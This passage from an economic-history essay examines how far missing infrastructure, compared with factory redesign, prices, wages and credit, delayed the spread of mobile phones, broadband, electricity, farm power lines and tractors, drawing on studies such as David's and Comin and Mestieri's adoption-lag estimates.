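Mobile networks later spread quickly in countries with few fixed lines. In 2000 Kenya had about 300,000 fixed lines for some 30 million people, and fewer than 130,000 mobile subscriptions. Mobile subscriptions then doubled about every 16 months, reaching about 25 million by 2010, though some people had more than one. A single mast can serve everyone within several kilometres, so operators did not need to run a wire to each home. Customers could also pay in advance, which made it practical to serve people without bank accounts or a credit history.

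The first commercial cellular network opened in Japan in 1979, about two decades before mobile phones took off in Kenya. Even if Nairobi had been given free masts in the mid-1980s, few people there would have used them, because a handheld phone cost nearly $4,000. The lack of a network held back adoption only once handsets were cheap, and even then it was partly because the government had yet to allow competing operators.

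### The internet

The World Wide Web became public in 1991, and most people who used it at home in the 1990s connected through a telephone line, using a modem that turned data into sounds the line could carry. By 2000 about half of American adults were online, but only about 3 per cent had broadband at home. Internet users without broadband could still send email, read the news and shop.

Watching video was much harder. An hour of modest-quality video, at one megabit per second, took about 18 hours to download with the fastest ordinary modem. YouTube started in 2005, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, when about half of American adults had broadband at home. Until then Netflix had used a much older network, the post, to send DVDs to its customers.

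If everyone had had free broadband in 2000, online video would almost certainly have spread sooner, perhaps by several years. But companies also needed cheaper storage, better video compression and permission from film studios, and waiting for these caused part of the delay. Most early broadband connections ran over existing telephone wires or television cables with new equipment at each end, so companies did not have to dig up every street.

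While households were short of fast connections, telecoms companies had far too much long-distance fibre-optic cable, which they had laid in the late 1990s hoping that traffic would grow rapidly. A commentary published by FEE, an American think tank, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that only 2.6 per cent of the capacity was in use and that much of the fibre might "remain dark forever". Several telecoms companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, but Princeton CITP notes that much of the fibre is still in use and that it helped make streaming and cloud computing possible.

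In 2001, local connections were the bottleneck for online video, even though the long-distance network had enormous spare capacity. Households with dial-up modems couldn't use that capacity to watch video, so making long-distance cable free would have added hardly any viewers, whereas free local broadband would have added many. Their traffic would also have filled some of the idle fibre. Once local connections improved, video companies could use long-distance cables that investors had already paid for.

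### How well does the pattern hold?

People can start using a new technology on an old network only if the network reaches them and the technology can work on it. Early motorists could drive on existing roads, and early internet users could connect over existing telephone lines, partly because engineers designed high-riding cars and modems. Most telephone customers and railway passengers had to wait for new lines.

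The most valuable uses also probably did not have to wait. Uses that involved long distances, heavy loads or large files had to wait because they needed the most from a network. Email needed very little and was valuable from the start. Most car journeys are short, and many were possible on the roads of 1910.

How much a delay matters also depends on the alternatives. Before the transcontinental railway, travellers could reach California by ship and cross Panama by train. Private investors financed the Panama railway, which opened in 1855, even though it cost more than $170,000 a mile and thousands of workers probably died building it. Long-distance trucks likewise competed with an existing railway network, so during a ten-year wait for highways the economy lost only the advantage that trucks had over trains.

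Companies sometimes build networks before there is demand for them, as investors in long-distance fibre discovered. AT&T made a similar mistake with the Picturephone, a video telephone it launched in Pittsburgh in 1970 for $160 a month. Few people wanted it at that price. Video calls became common decades later, after households had bought computers and broadband for other reasons and could make the calls at almost no extra cost.

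## Was electrification held back by power lines or by factories?

Most telephone customers had to wait for a wire, but a factory owner could buy a generator and make electricity on site. American factories still took almost forty years after the first central power stations opened to get half of their mechanical power from electric motors. Supporters of the long-buildup view treat this delay as their main example, and it now appears in many forecasts of how slowly AI will spread. Supporters of the built-afterwards view can also cite electrification for its order of events.

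### From the first power stations to the 1920s

Thomas Edison's companies opened the first central stations, which generate electricity for many customers at once, in 1881 and 1882. A manufacturer probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Most early motors produced less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague, who had worked for Edison, introduced reliable larger ones in 1885. Edison's company encouraged customers to buy them because they ran in the daytime, when lamps were off and its generators were idle. Even so, electric motors supplied only about 0.3 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery in 1889.

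The table shows approximate shares after that. Each factory figure up to 1930 is for the year before the one listed (1899, 1909 and so on).

| Year | Factory machine power from electric motors | Homes with electricity | Farms with electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | under 5% | 3% | – |
| 1910 | 25% | 8% in 1907, 16% in 1912 | – |
| 1920 | 53% | 35% | 2% |
| 1930 | 78% | 68% | 10% |
| 1940 | about 90% | 79% | 33% |
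| 1950 | – | 94% | 78% |

Homes took slightly longer than factories to pass the halfway mark in electrification, even though a family did not have to reorganise anything to use an electric lamp. The price of electricity, the cost of wiring an old house and the lack of a power line in the street were evidently enough to slow adoption for decades. The slow rise in the factory figures therefore does not prove that factories were hard to reorganise. To test that, we need to look at what manufacturers did with the motors.

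### How factories used power

A steam factory usually had one large engine, and Devine describes how its power reached the machines. The engine turned a line shaft, an iron or steel rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Leather belts connected the line shaft to shorter parallel shafts, and more belts ran from these down to the machines. To start a machine, a worker pulled a lever that moved its belt onto a turning pulley. In large factories, belts also passed through holes in the ceiling to turn the shafts on other floors.

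All the shafts turned from morning until night, even if only a few machines were in use. Friction in the shafts and belts used between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A broken shaft could stop a whole room, and a broken engine could stop the factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, so workers often carried materials back and forth between machines that should ideally have been side by side.

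At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, but shafts and belts still drove the looms, and the factory floor was otherwise unchanged.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use group drive, in which each of several motors turns a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors, each turning an average of about 120 feet of shaft. Group drive let managers stop one group of machines while the others kept running, and put departments in separate rooms or wings. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from a single engine.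 Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so this saved less than 1 per cent of those costs.

With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, so the factory needed no line shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the rest. Group drive had not allowed this, because the machines in each group still had to line up with a shaft, and the belts filled the space above them. Once the shafts were gone, factories could have lighter roofs, skylights and overhead cranes that carried materials anywhere on the floor. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building.

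In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker reported that factories with electric drive often produced 20 to 30 per cent more with the same machines, workers and floor space. He was summarising the experience of early enthusiasts, so the average factory may have gained less. But these gains were far larger than any possible coal saving, and they came from reorganising production. Unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, did not become the most common kind of electric drive until after the First World War.

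### Why unit drive took so long

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that electricity had also been slow to show up in those statistics. In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), a longer version of the argument, he imagined an observer in 1900 making Solow's remark about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

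David first explains that the old steam factories were still worth running. Suppose a steam factory costs £100,000 a year to run and an electric one £70,000, and that building either adds £50,000 a year. A newcomer would choose electricity, because it would cost £120,000 a year in total and steam would cost £150,000. An owner who already had a steam factory would keep it, because running it would cost £100,000 a year and replacing it with an electric one would cost £120,000. The owner would switch only when the steam factory wore out or an electric one cost less than £50,000 a year to run.

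Electricity also had to become cheaper. Its price, adjusted for inflation, fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, as David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. It then fell by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920, which left it more than three quarters lower than in 1902. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute the later part of this fall to large new power stations and regional networks. Electricity companies also largely escaped regulation by town governments, which made it easier to raise money for these networks.

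Manufacturers and engineers also had to learn how to design an electric factory and the machines for it. Machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and in 1901 most could not be connected directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30 per cent of their models. Devine quotes an engineer who complained that year that machines needed a complete redesign, but a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a "trend". The best design was not obvious either, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many purposes.

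Atkeson and Kehoe (2001) tested part of this explanation with a mathematical model in *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*. In the model, a manufacturer can get new technology only by closing a plant and building another, and then has to learn to run the new plant well. The new technology is only slightly better than the old at first, so manufacturers are reluctant to give up what they know. The model produces a delay of several decades in productivity growth, similar to the real one. If manufacturers can adopt new technology without building new plants, or have no extra stock of old knowledge to lose, the delay almost disappears.

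The model does not include power stations or power lines, so it shows that old plants and old skills could have caused a long delay without any shortage of electricity. But we cannot use it to determine whether a shortage made the real delay longer.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity is output relative to the combined labour, capital and other inputs that produced it. In American manufacturing, it grew by 0.2 per cent a year from 1909 to 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Electric motors could have had such a broad effect, unlike an invention specific to one industry, such as a better loom.

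Manufacturers also began to get more output from their buildings and machines. Capital per unit of output had risen in all 17 industry groups between 1899 and 1909, but it fell in 15 of them in the 1920s. It tended to fall most where electrification had gone furthest. We would expect this if unit drive let factories do without heavy shafts and strong multi-storey buildings, and move materials through faster.

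Electrification was only one cause of the growth in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Expensive labour gave manufacturers another reason to reorganise, and they began to hire more selectively and keep workers for longer. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites estimates that electrification accounted for between a quarter and half of the productivity growth.

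### How much of the delay was due to the power supply?

Devine gives the total horsepower that drove factory machinery, the electric share, and the proportion of motors that ran on electricity from a power company. Multiplying these gives the rough estimates below, in millions of horsepower.

| Year | All electric motors | Motors running on bought electricity | Steam, water and other non-electric drive |
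|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9.4 |
| 1909 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| 1919 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| 1929 | 33.7 | – | 9.5 |

Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers added slightly more non-electric power than electric power. The value of existing steam plants cannot explain this, since many of these engines were new. For many new factories, electricity must still have been too expensive, unavailable or unfamiliar. Non-electric capacity then stopped growing but did not fall until the 1920s, when manufacturers got rid of almost a third of it. David's point about old factories therefore fits the later part of the delay better than the earlier part. The table somewhat exaggerates the shift to electricity, because unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive for the same machines.

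In 1909, 64 per cent of motor capacity ran on electricity that factories generated themselves, so a large manufacturer could electrify without a power line. Factories' own supply more than doubled over the next decade, but bought electricity accounted for about two thirds of the growth in motor capacity.

Power lines mattered more to small firms than to large factories. Many small firms could not afford a power plant and rented space in large buildings where a shared shaft drove their machines. If power lines could have been built instantly and at no cost in 1905, thousands of these workshops would probably have installed motors. Large factories would mainly have saved money on power, which was a small part of their total costs.

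Some power companies had to work hard to find customers. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to design and install the system free of charge. In North Carolina, the Southern Power Company began investing in cotton mills that could use its electricity. A company with more customers than it could supply would have had little reason to do either. In these places, factory owners' lack of money and knowledge probably held back the use of electricity more than a lack of power lines did.

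Distance from a power station still made a difference. Damron studied reports on individual North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926, when the share of cotton mills using electricity rose from 5 to 83 per cent. In other industries, factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away. Factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were no more likely to use it than the most distant group, which suggests that most lines did not reach that far. Large parts of the state had no transmission lines nearby in 1912.

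The same study found that mills benefited from redesign. Mills that switched to electricity raised their output per worker by about 10 per cent relative to mills that did not. Fully electric mills were also more productive than those that combined electricity with steam or water power, although better-managed mills may have been more likely to convert completely.

### Britain and Japan

Britain built its network later than the United States, so the two countries allow a rough comparison of early and late infrastructure. Many small companies supplied Britain's electricity until Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. David and Wright report that British manufacturing productivity grew faster from 1929 to 1937 than from 1924 to 1929. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American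 ones.

This suggests that a lack of cheap purchased electricity had held British factories back. If old buildings and machines had been the only obstacle, a new grid would not have made much difference. But British manufacturers could copy American designs that had taken decades to develop, so they had less to learn by the time the grid arrived. Britain's productivity also grew much more slowly than America's, at 1.9 per cent a year from 1924 to 1937. Power supply was not the country's only problem, since it had lost export markets and its currency was overvalued in the 1920s.

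Japan had less old equipment to replace. Many of its small weaving workshops went straight from hand looms to electric looms without buying a steam engine. By 1930 Japanese factories were more electrified than American ones, using technology entirely from abroad. Productivity growth in Japanese manufacturing rose from 2.2 per cent a year in 1908–1920 to 4.3 per cent in the 1920s, a smaller increase than in the United States. Japan's experience supports David's view that existing factories and the need to work out new designs slowed the pioneers.

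### Is the delay exaggerated?

As with nuclear power, the length of the delay depends on the starting point. Atkeson and Kehoe note that electricity took 50 years to provide half of factory power if we count from 1869, early in the development of modern generators and motors. It took only 20 years to go from 5 to 50 per cent. The first figure includes years when nobody could buy a good industrial motor, so it is a poor measure of how slowly manufacturers adopted them.

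Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, challenge the idea that factories needed decades to benefit from electricity. They used census data on industries in large American urban counties between 1890 and 1940. If cheap electricity raised productivity quickly, then in counties near hydroelectric plants, but not elsewhere, productivity should have grown faster in industries that used a lot of power than in other industries. This comparison removes the effect of advantages that every industry in a county shared, such as a good river port.

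Researchers found that energy-intensive industries within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were already pulling ahead by 1900. By 1920, the productivity of a fairly energy-intensive industry had grown about 10 per cent more, relative to a less energy-intensive one, in counties near hydropower than elsewhere. The industries also changed their mix of workers and used more capital within about ten years. When they compared industries without considering location, the familiar long delay reappeared. The researchers concluded that the effects of electrification were slow nationally but fast where cheap power was available.

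This is the best evidence that the power supply accounted for much of the national delay, but it does not show that these factories quickly obtained the full benefits of unit drive. The researchers acknowledge that some of the factories' gains probably came directly from cheaper energy. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factory power nationally in 1899, so the earliest gains must have been concentrated in a few places or had other causes as well.

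Other critics accept the history but doubt that it applies to computers. The economist Jack Triplett argued that computer prices had fallen so much faster than electricity prices that one transition is a poor guide to the timing of the other. David replied that the gap was smaller than it looked. By one estimate, the price of computer services, including software, fell by 7.9 per cent a year between 1987 and 1993, compared with 7.0 per cent for electricity between 1899 and 1948. Triplett thought this estimate missed much of the fall in computer prices. David argued more convincingly that price matters less than how easily users can change the rest of the way they work.

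David also calculated that motors' share of factory power and computers' share of the services provided by business equipment both grew by about 26 per cent a year in their early decades. The match is weaker than it appears because the computer figure includes improvements in quality and is partly extrapolated. David warned that such matches could be coincidences and that the history of the dynamo could not predict the path of the computer. The dynamo's history shows that a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity, but not that every technology will.

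### American farms

The evidence that a shortage of power lines held back electrification is much stronger for farms. In 1930 only 10 per cent of American farms had electricity, compared with about 85 per cent of other homes. A farmer did not need a new building to use a lamp, a water pump or a refrigerator. Some farmers bought small generators with batteries, but these were expensive for the power they produced and usually ran little more than lights and small appliances. A farm's own generator was therefore a much poorer substitute for a power line than a large factory's was.

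Private companies had not built the lines because they expected to lose money. A line's cost depends mostly on its length, but its income depends on how many customers it serves and how much electricity they use. A mile of city street might have dozens of customers, while a mile of country road often had about three. Companies typically estimated that a rural line cost $1,500 to $2,000 a mile, or at least $500 per farm at that density, and often asked farmers to pay the cost in advance. They also expected farmers to use little electricity and charged high rates, which discouraged farmers from using more.

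President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 to make low-interest loans for rural power lines. Most of the loans went to cooperatives set up by farmers. Engineers brought the cost below $1,000 a mile by simplifying the lines and standardising construction. The share of farms with electricity rose from about 13 per cent in 1935 to 33 per cent in 1940. It reached 48 per cent in 1945, despite wartime shortages of materials, and 78 per cent in 1950.

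Many farmers had wanted electricity before 1935 and could pay for it over 20 years or more, but not in advance. The cooperatives repaid nearly all of their loans, so the companies had probably been too pessimistic about some areas. When cooperatives started to organise in an area, some companies hurried to build lines along the most promising roads there. But the loans' low interest rates were a subsidy, and some of the more remote lines might never have been profitable without it.

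The economists Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini studied how electricity affected rural counties as the grid expanded between 1930 and 1960. They compared counties that gained access early with those that gained it later, using the opening dates of large power plants and each county's distance from them. In the short run, access increased farm employment, the farm population and property values, but had little effect on other local businesses. Counties with early access kept growing faster for decades after the whole country had electricity. In remote areas, most of the long-run growth was in farming, while near cities, farm employment fell as suburbs spread.

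Late electrification therefore did lasting harm to a county. As with the Midwestern railway towns, the harm to the whole country may have been smaller.

About the same share of farms had electricity in 1945 as other homes had in 1920. Missing lines caused only part of this 25-year gap, since many farmers were poor and the Depression and the war slowed electrification. But the share of farms with electricity rose by 20 percentage points between 1935 and 1940, when farm incomes were still low. Loans like those made in that period could probably have brought the increase forward by most of a decade if they had been offered in 1925.

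## How long do new technologies take to spread, and how much of that is infrastructure?

Most of the evidence on railways, cars and electricity comes from a few rich countries, but economists have estimated how long a wider range of technologies took to reach the rest of the world. The averages run to several decades, but they don't separate time spent building infrastructure from other causes of delay. To judge how much infrastructure matters, we need to compare technologies that depended on new networks with those that did not, such as the farm tractor.

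### Estimating when a technology arrived

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the past two centuries, from steamships and railways to mobile phones and the internet. They estimated adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Good records of the first users are rare, so they inferred the lags from figures that many countries publish, such as the tonnage of merchant ships or the output of power stations.

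They reasoned that the use of a technology grows fastest just after it arrives and then slows. A simplified version of their equation is

ln(use) = A + B × t + C × ln(t − T),

where t is the year and T is the year of arrival. A covers the country's income and other national differences, and B is a steady trend that all countries share. The last term adds growth of C/(t − T) a year. With C = 1, that is about 20 per cent a year five years after arrival, and 2 per cent a year after fifty. If growth is slowing more sharply in one country than in another, the technology probably arrived there more recently. Comin and Hobijn estimated B and C from American data, then looked for the arrival date that best fitted each of the other countries.

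Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier version of the study, dates the arrival of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The lags from an American steamboat patent of 1788 are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years.

The lag averaged 45 years across all technologies and countries in the published study and 47 in the earlier version. The earlier version also reports a median of 35 years and a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Differences between technologies accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the lag, and differences between countries for 18 per cent. Infrastructure could contribute to both, because the amount needed varies by technology and the amount available varies by country.

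Newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention. The average lag was 118 years for ships, 46 for cars and 8 for the internet, and it fell by 4.3 years with each later decade of invention. However, the method exaggerates the recent part of this fall, because the data ended in 2003 and Comin and Hobijn used only countries with more than ten years of figures. A country that first went online in 1998, 15 years after their starting date for the internet, was therefore left out of the average. The long-run acceleration is probably real, since the trend was almost the same among technologies invented before 1950, which had at least 50 years to reach latecomers.

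The estimates have other weaknesses. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of them, mostly because they implied that a technology arrived more than ten years before its invention. The estimated date of arrival can also differ from the date of first use. The study counts electricity from 1882, when a commercial power station opened in New York, yet it estimates a lag of about 20 years for the United States because American electricity output grew as if the country had started that much later. The lag may therefore include some of the time companies spent building the first power stations and lines.

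### Arrival and intensity of use

A technology can arrive in a country but remain rare there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) therefore estimated both the adoption lag, which is how long a technology takes to arrive, and the intensity of use, which is how much a country uses it in the long run, after allowing for the country's income. On a graph of use against time, a longer lag moves the curve to the right and a lower intensity moves it down.

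They covered 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The table shows some of their results. The last column compares the average country with a group of 17 rich, mostly Western countries.

| Technology | Starting date | Average lag (years) | Intensity of use relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48% |
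| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 30% |
| Harvesters | 1912 | 36 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The gap between Western and other countries has narrowed in how long technologies take to arrive, but widened in how intensively they are used. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach Western countries and 79 years to reach others. For one invented in 1980, the lags are about 11 and 14 years. Over the same period, the typical intensity of use outside the West fell from about 55 per cent of the Western level to about 25 per cent.

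Missing infrastructure is more likely to reduce how intensively a country uses a technology than to delay its arrival. A few wealthy people can import cars into a country with bad roads, but most other people there may not find a car worth buying for decades. Comin and Mestieri mention roads as one possible reason for differences in intensity, along with taxes, political opposition and a lack of credit, but do not estimate how much each contributes.

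In the table, mobile phones and personal computers have the same average lag and similar intensities, even though mobile phones needed a new network of masts and a personal computer needed only a wall socket. This suggests that a new network need not delay a technology's arrival by much, although both averages probably leave out many latecomers. Most countries used tractors and harvesters as sparingly as telephones, even though farm machines do not depend on a national network in the same way, so something other than networks must account for much of the low intensity. Cheap farm labour is a likely cause, since it gives farmers less reason to buy machines.

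Other estimates also point to causes besides infrastructure. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that the speed of adoption depended most on a country's education, type of government, openness to trade and use of predecessor technologies. The use of predecessors partly reflects infrastructure, since a country with telephone lines can easily add dial-up internet. In the first version of their work on lags (2006), they attributed long lags largely to little schooling and a lack of openness to trade. But countries with good schools also tend to have good roads and power supplies, so it is hard to separate the effects of schooling from those of infrastructure.

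### More recent technologies

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) repeated Comin and Mestieri's analysis with more recent data and 31 technologies. The average lag was 41 years, but it was 2 years for 4G mobile networks, 23 for wind power, 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. The report attributes such differences partly to whether a technology can use existing infrastructure.

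Solar power does not fit this explanation well, because a household can put a panel on its roof without waiting for a new network. WIPO counts solar from 1954, when Bell Labs made the first silicon solar cell, but solar cells remained far too expensive for most uses for decades. It counts 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, after engineers had finished most of the development. Much of the difference between 2 and 56 years therefore comes from the choice of starting point.

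The 4G figures still show how fast operators built the network, because they count everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it. Operators built the network very quickly once they had masts and customers from earlier generations of mobile phone.

Genetically modified crops need even less infrastructure, since farmers can plant the seed with the equipment they already own. The delay comes before the seed goes on sale, because it takes an average of about 16.5 years to get from discovery to regulatory approval. Once farmers could buy modified cotton, it took roughly ten years to cover 80 per cent of cotton land in the United States and five years in South Africa.

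Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *The diffusion of new technologies*, measured diffusion within the United States by searching patents, job adverts and companies' calls with investors for phrases associated with new technologies. Silicon Valley and the north-eastern cities produced 56 per cent of the technologies with the greatest economic impact. In a 2021 version of the study, Bloom, Hassan and colleagues estimated that jobs involving a technology take around 50 years to spread to other places. The jobs spread faster to less skilled workers than to other places. ITIF (2021), an American think tank, reports from the same research that average pay in these jobs falls by 15 per cent in the first decade.

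American cities have had electricity and telephones for a long time, so a lack of basic networks cannot explain why the jobs spread so slowly. Online job adverts do not go back 50 years, so the 50-year figure must be an extrapolation. The location of jobs is also a poor measure of where a technology is used, because people all over the country can use software written in California.

### How long networks take to grow

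Grübler found the S-curve even in the spread of medieval monasteries. The abbey of Cîteaux, founded in 1098, became the mother house of about 740 Cistercian monasteries. Monks founded about 80 per cent of them in the movement's first hundred years, and nearly half between 1125 and 1155. Each monastery needed buildings and land, but the order did not have to wait for a new shared network.

Grübler also measured how long transport networks took to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of their eventual size. In the United States this took about 30 years for canals, 55 for railways and 60 for surfaced roads.

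If a network follows a logistic curve, the standard mathematical form of the S-curve, we can convert its growth time into an early doubling time:

doubling time = growth time × ln(2) / ln(81) ≈ 0.16 × growth time.

Canals doubled about every five years at first, and railways and roads about every nine. For comparison, the number of public chargers for electric cars has recently doubled every two to four years in the United States, Europe and China.

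Travellers between large eastern cities had a railway long before the network reached its final size, so a growth time of 55 years does not mean that passengers waited 55 years for a train. Railway companies kept adding lines partly because settlers kept moving west. The growth time is also not a limit on how fast railways could be built, since American railway mileage more than tripled in the 1850s, faster than the fitted curve implies. The number of cars also grew much faster than the length of surfaced road, so the growth of a network can be a poor guide to the growth of its use.

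### The dispute over energy transitions

Researchers disagree about whether changes from one energy source to another have to be slow. Vaclav Smil, who has written several histories of energy, argues that they take decades. In a passage that his critic Benjamin Sovacool (2021) quotes, Smil calls them "inherently prolonged affairs", particularly in large countries that use a lot of energy and already have expensive infrastructure. Coal, for example, supplied about 5 per cent of the world's energy in 1840 and did not reach half until about 1900.

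Sovacool's *How long will it take?* (2016) challenges this view with faster examples. Nuclear power grew from about 4 per cent of France's electricity in 1970 to about 40 per cent in 1982. In Brazil, cars that could run on petrol or ethanol went on sale in 2003 and made up most new car sales within three years. Brazilian filling stations had already been selling ethanol for more than 20 years, so drivers did not have to wait for a new network. France had to build dozens of reactors, although it could connect them to an existing grid.

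In *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, Grübler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) replied that Sovacool was comparing different things, because the slow examples are changes in whole energy systems, while many of the fast ones are smaller changes that researchers have defined and measured differently. In *The history and politics of energy transitions*, Sovacool (2016) also acknowledged that definitions of an energy transition vary. One definition is the time between the introduction of a new energy source and its reaching a substantial share of the market, which leaves open what counts as an introduction or a substantial share.

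Nuclear power took 12 years to supply 40 per cent of France's electricity if counted from 1970, and 40 years if counted from Fermi's reactor. The 12-year figure is the better guide to how fast a country can build a technology that already works.

It also matters whether we count new sales or everything in use. Suppose owners replace a twentieth of a country's cars each year. Even if every new car were electric from tomorrow, it would take ten years for half of the cars on the road to be electric. This delay would come entirely from people keeping their old cars until they wear out, not from infrastructure.

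Allowing for these differences, Smil and Sovacool disagree less than they seem to. Whole energy systems have changed slowly, but some parts have changed within about ten years. The slow cases alone don't show that construction was the obstacle, because coal users also had to buy new stoves and engines, and many had cheap wood.

### The American tractor

The tractor is a useful comparison because it needed little new infrastructure. It worked in the farmer's own fields, and fuel suppliers and mechanics were already spreading through the countryside to serve cars. The table gives approximate numbers on American farms.

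| Year | Tractors | Horses and mules |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1,000 | 24 million |
| 1920 | 246,000 | 25 million |
| 1930 | 920,000 | 19 million |
| 1940 | 1.6 million | 14 million |
| 1950 | 3.4 million | 8 million |
| 1960 | 4.7 million | 3 million |

Nearly half of American farms had a tractor by 1950, about 40 years after tractors first went on sale in significant numbers. A shortage of factories was not the main reason tractors spread so slowly. Ford alone made about 100,000 tractors in 1923, and manufacturers had plenty of idle capacity in the 1930s. Limited production did slow adoption during the Second World War, when the government rationed farm machinery. Electric motors spread at a similar pace, taking about 40 years to supply half of the mechanical power in factories.

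Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, asked whether the slow spread of tractors could be explained without any obstacle to adoption. They used a standard economic model in which farmers choose the cheapest way to do their work at current prices. The model reproduces the speed of adoption between 1910 and 1960. Tractors improved over the period, but wages mattered more. Horses required many more hours of labour, so they became relatively unprofitable only once labour was expensive.

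Suppose horses and their feed cost a farmer $600 a year and require 1,500 hours of work, while a tractor costs $900 and requires 500 hours. The tractor costs $300 more and saves 1,000 hours, so it pays only if labour costs more than 30 cents an hour. At 20 cents, a sensible farmer keeps the horses. The tractor becomes the cheaper choice if wages rise to 40 cents, or if wages stay at 20 cents but a better design cuts its annual cost to $750, because it then pays at any wage above 15 cents.

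An earlier version of *Frictionless technology diffusion* also includes the prices of horses and mules. A fall in these prices makes a tractor less worthwhile. If the farmer's horses cost $450 a year instead of $600, the original tractor saves money only at wages above 45 cents.

The timing fits this account. Farm wages fell sharply in the early 1930s, and farmers added only about 650,000 tractors over the whole decade. After adjusting for inflation, wages roughly doubled in the 1940s, and farmers added about 1.8 million tractors despite wartime rationing.

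One objection to the model comes from Gross (2017), who argues in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that the number of jobs a tractor could do changed, as well as the number of farms buying one. Early models could plough and pull harvesting machines, which suited wheat farms, but they were little use for weeding between rows of maize or cotton. In the 1920s, manufacturers began to sell tractors that could do this. Tractors spread quickly where they were useful, so the slow national average combines fast adoption on some farms with almost none on others. This is compatible with Manuelli and Seshadri's emphasis on quality, but it gives the limits of early tractors a larger role.

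Wages are also a fixed input to the model, although the adoption of tractors may have partly caused the wage changes that are supposed to explain it. Tractors reduce the need for farm workers, which tends to lower their wages, while workers who leave for the city make the remaining labour more expensive and tractors more attractive.

A model without frictions can also match national totals even if many individual farmers faced frictions. The historian Sally Clarke found that many Midwestern farms were large enough to profit from a tractor in 1929 but did not have one. She attributed the later increase in tractor ownership partly to the New Deal, which stabilised crop prices and made loans easier to get. Her evidence suggests that debt and risk delayed some purchases that the farmers in Manuelli and Seshadri's model would have made at once.

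None of these explanations depends on a missing infrastructure network. Better machines, higher wages and easier credit would all have sped up the tractor's adoption, whereas free roads or power lines would probably have made little difference.

The international figures for tractors are less reliable than the American ones. WIPO's average lag is 65 years, longer than for electricity or cars, but the median, the 90th percentile and the 99th percentile are all 69 years. A lag of 69 years from 1892 gives an arrival date of 1961, the year the United Nations' main series of farm statistics begins. For many countries, the estimate probably reflects the start of the data rather than the arrival of the first tractors.

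### Inferring the cause of a long lag

The tractor shows that a technology can take decades to spread without waiting for infrastructure, so a long lag is weak evidence that infrastructure caused the delay. But the fact that electricity took about as long as tractors doesn't show that infrastructure caused it no delay. Two technologies can take 40 years to spread for different reasons, and the lack of power lines clearly delayed electricity on American farms.

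A short lag is also weak evidence that infrastructure is unimportant. The internet has an average lag of only about six years, partly because it could use existing telephone lines.

The averages also leave out technologies that failed, a weakness they share with the argument from chronology. Comin and Mestieri started with a database of 104 technologies and kept 25 that had good data and were in use across rich and poor countries. They assumed these 25 were representative of all technologies invented in the period, but a technology that never spread widely could not meet their criteria.

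A lack of filling stations may have slowed the spread of hydrogen cars. Carmakers have sold them to the public for more than ten years, but few places have hydrogen stations and few people have bought one. The fuel is also expensive, and battery cars have improved, so more stations might not have been enough to make hydrogen cars common.

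## How fast can physical capacity be built when demand is urgent?

Most measurements of adoption lags cover ordinary times, when builders were often waiting for customers, loans or permission. Wars and well-funded commercial projects are a better guide to how fast people can build when buyers will take everything produced.

### Growth after a sudden rise in demand

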